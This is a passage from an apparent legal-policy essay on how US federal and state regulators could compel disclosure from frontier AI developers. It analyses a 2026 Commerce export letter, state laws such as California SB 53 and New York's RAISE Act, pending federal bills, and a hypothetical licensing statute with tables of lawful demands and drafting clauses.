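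Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the June 12 letter. He testified that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which he said was CAISI's job. That is a good reason to restrict a dangerous product, but it also means that what CAISI learns from voluntary tests may help BIS decide whom to restrict. This could make a cautious developer hesitate to volunteer, although refusing could be worse given Kessler's warning.

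The critics' phrase describes the commercial effect better than the law. A developer that skips the review and launches its model breaks no law unless Commerce sends it a letter, and an export letter can't stop Americans from using a model if the company can check who they are. The framework also leaves out open models. But every leading American developer has foreign customers and foreign engineers, and Anthropic found that it couldn't quickly separate them from the rest. For these companies, the threat of a letter might work almost as well as a licensing law.

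Some critics suspected that the controls were retaliation against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June 12 letter. If Anthropic could prove that Lutnick meant to punish it for its public position, it would have a First Amendment claim like the NRA's in *Vullo*, and the APA exemption would not block that claim. The quick withdrawal of the controls and the request to OpenAI, which was on better terms with the government, are evidence against a retaliatory motive.

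Several of the strongest critics want the government to have more formal power. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write standards and a process if the government is going to decide whether models are available. Anthropic said on the day of the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute. These critics object to the use of a private letter with no published standard, because neither the company nor anyone else can predict such a letter or effectively appeal it. I expect that objection to remain after this administration's dispute with Anthropic ends.

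### Since September

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. They promised internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on December 3, the signatories agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have the board committees meet by January 31 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Under the published terms, most of the new information goes to auditors and directors, not to the government.

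The FTC has taken the more traditional route, which doesn't depend on companies needing its approval. Its chairman opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and produce documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

In November BIS addressed remote access again, this time with a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS appears to be claiming more authority than before, since it used to advise that providing computing power wasn't an export. The rule is easier to defend than the June 12 letter because it covers shipments of physical chips, but it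 doesn't settle whether using a model counts as an export.

The same rule contains a published disclosure condition. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are going to a company headquartered in the United States and certain reporting requirements are met. Anyone can comment on the condition for 60 days, and a company that would rather not report can apply for a licence.

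## Writing a licensing law for advanced AI development

Conner, Rozenshtein and Anthropic all wanted a statute instead of private letters. Executive Order 14409 wouldn't prevent one, since its statement that it creates no licence applies only to its own testing section. But Congress could decide who needs permission and still leave the agency without enough information, because a power to approve doesn't automatically include a power to require disclosure.

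### A law that forgot about information

Suppose Congress passes a Training Runs Act that bars anyone from training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations without approval from a new Compute Office. The office may approve a run only if it finds that neither the run nor the resulting model will unreasonably endanger the public. Anyone who trains such a model without approval risks a fine. The Act doesn't mention conditions, reports, inspections or subpoenas.

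Tarn, a hypothetical developer, applies for approval to train its next model, and the office makes seven demands. These are the likely results under the four-part test for disclosure conditions and the limits on paperwork, searches and compelled speech.

| Demand | Verdict | Confidence | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run's planned compute and hardware | Lawful | High | The office can't tell what it is approving without them |
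| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Lawful | Fairly high | They bear directly on the finding the office must make |
| A safety plan | Lawful | Fairly high | The danger depends partly on Tarn's precautions |
| Access to the weights | Tests on Tarn's computers: probably lawful during the run. A copy: probably unlawful | Low for tests, moderate for a copy | The Act gives no inspection power, and the office can test without a copy |
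| Logs after approval | Lawful during the run, doubtful afterwards | Moderate | The office needs a decision that the logs could affect |
| Details of unrelated internal models | Unlawful | High | They have no bearing on this run |
| Records of a cloud provider that hasn't applied | Unlawful | Very high | The provider wants nothing from the office |

Compute figures are easy to justify, but the office gets them only from developers that apply. A developer that put its run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would not need approval, and the office couldn't make it prove the number. Honest developers might also calculate the total differently, since the Act doesn't specify whether to count trial runs or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

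A standard form for every developer would need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, even if only four companies train models this large.

Tarn can't test a model it hasn't trained yet. The office can ask about earlier models and small trial versions of the new one. If the danger is still unclear, it can refuse to approve the run, as the FDA can refuse to approve a drug when it has too little information. As with Calder's permit, the office might not have that option if Congress had told it to approve every run unless it found a danger.

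The safety plan should cover what Tarn will do, such as when it would stop the run and who could copy the weights. A demand for Tarn's opinion on whether AI threatens humanity would more closely resemble the reporting requirement that California lost in *X Corp.* If the office writes the plan into its approval, each promise becomes a condition that must have its own connection to the danger.

Access to the weights is the hardest demand to judge. The new weights don't exist when Tarn applies, so the office has to make access a continuing condition. It can argue that it couldn't have found the run safe without being able to test the model partway through. But after *Loper Bright* a judge would have to find the power to impose that condition in a statute that never mentions inspections, and under *Burger* the statute itself is supposed to limit what inspectors may do. Demanding a copy of the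 weights is harder to defend, because the office could run the same tests on Tarn's machines.

The office has a better argument for requiring logs, based on the California electricity case. It could say that it can approve a training run lasting months only because it would learn of trouble in time to suspend the run. After training ends, the office probably has nothing left to decide, so this argument no longer applies when people start using the model.

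Fewer internal models now count as "unrelated" than once did. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice an earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research and development. The office can ask about an internal model that Tarn uses to write the training code or monitor the run for problems, but it has no reason to ask about one that only processes expense claims.

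The office can't order the cloud provider to hand over anything, but it might refuse a licence to any developer whose contract forbids the provider from sharing records of that developer's own run, as the FCC refused licences to stations with certain network contracts. That would get the office Tarn's records, but not those of a developer training in the same data centre while avoiding the office.

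### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that rely on publication and reporting, and none requires developers to wait for approval. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The law also protects employees who report safety violations, so the state may learn of problems the company did not disclose.

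New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, includes a duty somewhat like a licensing requirement. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement covers the company's identity, contacts and in some cases owners, but not its models.

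The department will learn more from incident reports, which are due within 72 hours, but these can be short. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the required contents: the date, why the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials will usually have further questions. The amended Act gives the department broad rulemaking and enforcement authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may be able to require fuller answers without new legislation.

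The legislature's original bill would have obtained disclosure more directly, by letting the attorney general read unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version, which follows California's law more closely, sends reports to a new office in the department instead.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These summaries cover models that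 may never be released to the public.

State fines are modest. BillTrack50 (2025) puts California's maximum at $1 million, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same figure for a first violation in New York. Illinois can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly where the main duties begin in New York and Illinois, a first fine could be at most 0.2 percent of revenue. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent. A company with something damaging to hide might prefer to pay the state fine, although customers and investors would probably notice.

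### Federal bills

None of the federal proposals is law. Bills now before Congress will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, makes the broadest demand for information. The Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On request, a developer would have to give the department whatever it needed for the testing, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a model without complying.

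Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls this a de facto regulatory scheme because the duty to supply information carries a penalty. That fairly describes the pressure on developers, but the department would not approve anything, so a developer that answered every question could release a model that had failed every test. The bill also contains no confidentiality clause, which is strange for a law about handing over weights. Developers would have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

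Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a *large* developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Such a developer could not develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. As in New York, the statement is about the company, and the official who receives it has no power to refuse it.

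The useful information would come from other duties. Developers would publish a report on each new model at release and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also send a summary of risks from internal use about every three months. A *very large* developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire an outside assessor and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessor would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

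The bill creates a licence for assessors, who would have to explain their methods, disclose who funds them and show that they are independent of the AI industry. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be not safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This is a sensible use of an approval because assessors want to enter a new market and hold most of the information about their own independence.

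Some of the bill's disclosure provisions need redrafting. Section 5(n) requires a very large developer to show officials the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials on request, but the bill omits that duty from the list of breaches that carry a fine. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance. For the separate annual audit, one subsection gives officials only a redacted report, while another seems to require an unredacted copy. Because the bill contains no subpoena power, it would be no more effective than the Training Runs Act at getting records from a cloud provider.

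The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A developer might therefore benefit from having disclosed little, unlike an applicant for a licence.

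Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. A letter like the one of June 12 would be unenforceable if it were based on that risk. Commerce might answer that it was acting for a different reason, such as the risk of diversion to a foreign military.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, including any approval requirement tied to an assessment of catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state could argue that a law it had already passed isn't "new", so the sponsors should settle that in the bill's text.

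Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses ordinary information powers. The Homeland Security Department could issue subpoenas, and the clause isn't limited to developers, so it probably covers a cloud provider's records. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. If the department ordered a company to shut down or restrict a model, it would check compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The duties apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and offer it to others, so a lab that kept its models to itself would have no duty to report.

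A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new federal department has written rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life. The department would therefore need access long before a developer asked to deploy a system.

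Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require outside evaluators to be licensed. Missing information would therefore tend to weaken the government's case. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. His plan is the closest of these proposals to the Training Runs Act, except that evaluators on site would depend less on what a developer chose to tell them.

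| Law or proposal | How information would reach officials | What refusal could cost |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publication and incident reports | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Publication, incident reports and a company filing | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publication, reports and published audit results | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
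| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Express power, with release conditional on answering | At least $1 million a day, and no release |
| FRONTIER Act | Publication, reports and assessors' files | Up to $1 million a day for most duties; $10,000 a day for failing to file the company statement |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Express powers: subpoenas, incident reports and some inspections | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million after an emergency order |
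| Sanders-Casar bill | Condition of approval, plus monitoring | No approval; up to 20 years in prison for some violations |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluators | A block on the model, if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators in labs | Possibly a block on training |

### Relying on approvals or on express powers

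The best argument for approvals is speed. A developer whose chips sit idle until it gets approval will want to answer within days, whereas a company that fights a subpoena can spend months in court. An approval can also put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about its own run. Tarn has to show that its run is safe enough, so the office doesn't have to guess which of Tarn's documents would show otherwise.

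That advantage mostly disappears when training ends, because by then Tarn has the weights. The FDA had a similar problem with promised studies before 2007. Congress could require a second approval before release, but a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it. If the model is helping to build its successor, those months may be when officials most need information.

Express information powers can reach people and companies that haven't applied for a licence, such as cloud providers, developers just below the licensing threshold and former employees. They also let a developer challenge a subpoena in court while it continues training, whereas if it objected to a question on its licence application, it would have to wait to train. Court involvement can help officials too, although they might see it as an obstacle, because a court order is harder to ignore than an official's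 letter and a judge can narrow an excessive demand without rejecting all of it.

A subpoena can't produce a test result that doesn't exist, though, and an agency new to the subject may not know what to ask for. A better law would probably use an approval requirement to get the few facts officials need before a training run, and express powers to get everything else. If Congress would pass only one, an approval requirement is better for stopping dangerous training runs, and an express power, which the EU chose, is better for learning what the industry is doing.

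### Objections to licensing itself

Critics often argue that licensing protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors, while a small competitor may spend its first year on paperwork. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors reply that the bill covers only companies with very large research spending, which leaves smaller firms free to build their products (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

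That works well for most start-ups, but it leaves a gap. The FRONTIER Act counts a lab as large only if it has both high spending and substantial revenue, so a lab that spent $5 billion on research and sold almost nothing would have to report incidents but would escape the registration and audit duties. The compute threshold has a similar weakness. Officials may raise it but not lower it, even though the bill requires them to consider more efficient algorithms, which could make smaller runs dangerous.

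Licensing can also favour established companies when regulators examine only what is new. A licence for future training runs would leave today's models in much the same position as the chemicals already on sale when the EPA began its reviews. Established developers own most of those models, so a fair law would also require information about them.

A different objection applies to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would seem to outlaw systems already in use. The bill bans any system with a listed "precursor" trait, and one such trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill also covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

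This would discourage disclosure, whatever the merits of the ban. A developer that reported such a capability would be admitting an offence, and a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination. The safest course might be not to run the test. Chemical companies had a weaker incentive of this kind under the 1976 Act. Supporters of the ban could fairly reply that if a capability is dangerous enough to ban, reporting it shouldn't give developers immunity. A compromise would be to require the test and reduce the penalty for a developer that reports the result and stops work promptly.

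Opponents also worry that developers will train abroad or fall behind Chinese rivals. A high threshold for requiring a license would limit delays to a few very large training runs, and a deadline for the regulator's decisions would help keep those delays short. To discourage companies from moving, the law could cover any model offered in the United States, wherever it was trained. It would do much less about foreign models that are never offered there.

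Political abuse is a harder problem. The FCC has used merger approvals to obtain promises about diversity programmes and news coverage, and a future official could use a training licence to influence what a chatbot says about the President. Clear standards, published reasons and quick court review would reduce that risk, and they resemble the First Amendment safeguards that Mark and Scher describe. Those safeguards also place the burden of proof on the government, so a drafter might put the burden on the developer before training and on the government when it wants to stop a release.

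### Clauses and the gaps they close

A drafter who lacks the votes to pass every provision should start with the required finding and the subpoena power. An applicant may gain by staying silent if the law doesn't require the finding, and the agency needs the subpoena power to compel answers from anyone who hasn't applied.

| Clause | Gap it closes | Where to find a model |
|---|---|---|
| The agency may approve a run only after finding it safe enough | Silence could otherwise force an approval | The federal drug statute |
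| Applicants must supply listed facts and anything else reasonably needed for that finding | The agency would have to argue for an implied power | Section 308 of the Communications Act |
| An exemption from the Paperwork Reduction Act, or a fast route through it | Clearance usually takes three to four months, and applicants can leave an uncleared form blank | Congress would have to write one |
| The agency may suspend a finished model | It would have no decision left for later reports to inform | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
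| Approvals carry reporting duties with dates | Companies can postpone undated promises for years | The 180-day reports in the 2022 drug law |
| The agency may subpoena anyone with relevant records | Cloud providers and developers below the threshold never apply | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Officials may test models on the developer's computers, under security rules and with a chance to object | Courts may not imply an inspection power, and copied weights can leak | The assessors' access in the FRONTIER Act is a start |
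| The agency may order a new test | Nobody may have done the relevant study | The 2016 chemicals law |
| The duties also cover models already in use | Older products would escape questions | The EU AI Act gives their developers until August 2027 |
| The agency may move the threshold up or down | Smaller runs may become dangerous | The FRONTIER Act's review every two years, without its ban on lowering |
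| Every information duty carries a fine, with suspension for serious refusal | A threat to stop a huge run over a late report isn't believable | The AI Kill Switch Act's two levels of fine |
| The law states in advance what officials may publish or share | Secrets may leak, and a broken promise of secrecy could mean compensation, as in *Monsanto* | The post-1978 pesticide law |
| Developers that report their own violations pay less | Testing could otherwise only hurt them | AI Kill Switch Act |
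| Employees may report problems without retaliation | Companies choose which facts to send | California SB 53 |
| The agency must decide by a deadline and give reasons, but a missed deadline doesn't approve the run | Officials could stall, or an applicant could wait them out | The 180-day limit in the federal drug statute |
| Officials may not use other approvals to obtain what this law covers | A private letter could bypass all the other clauses | FRONTIER Act, section 8(l), extended beyond imminent catastrophes |
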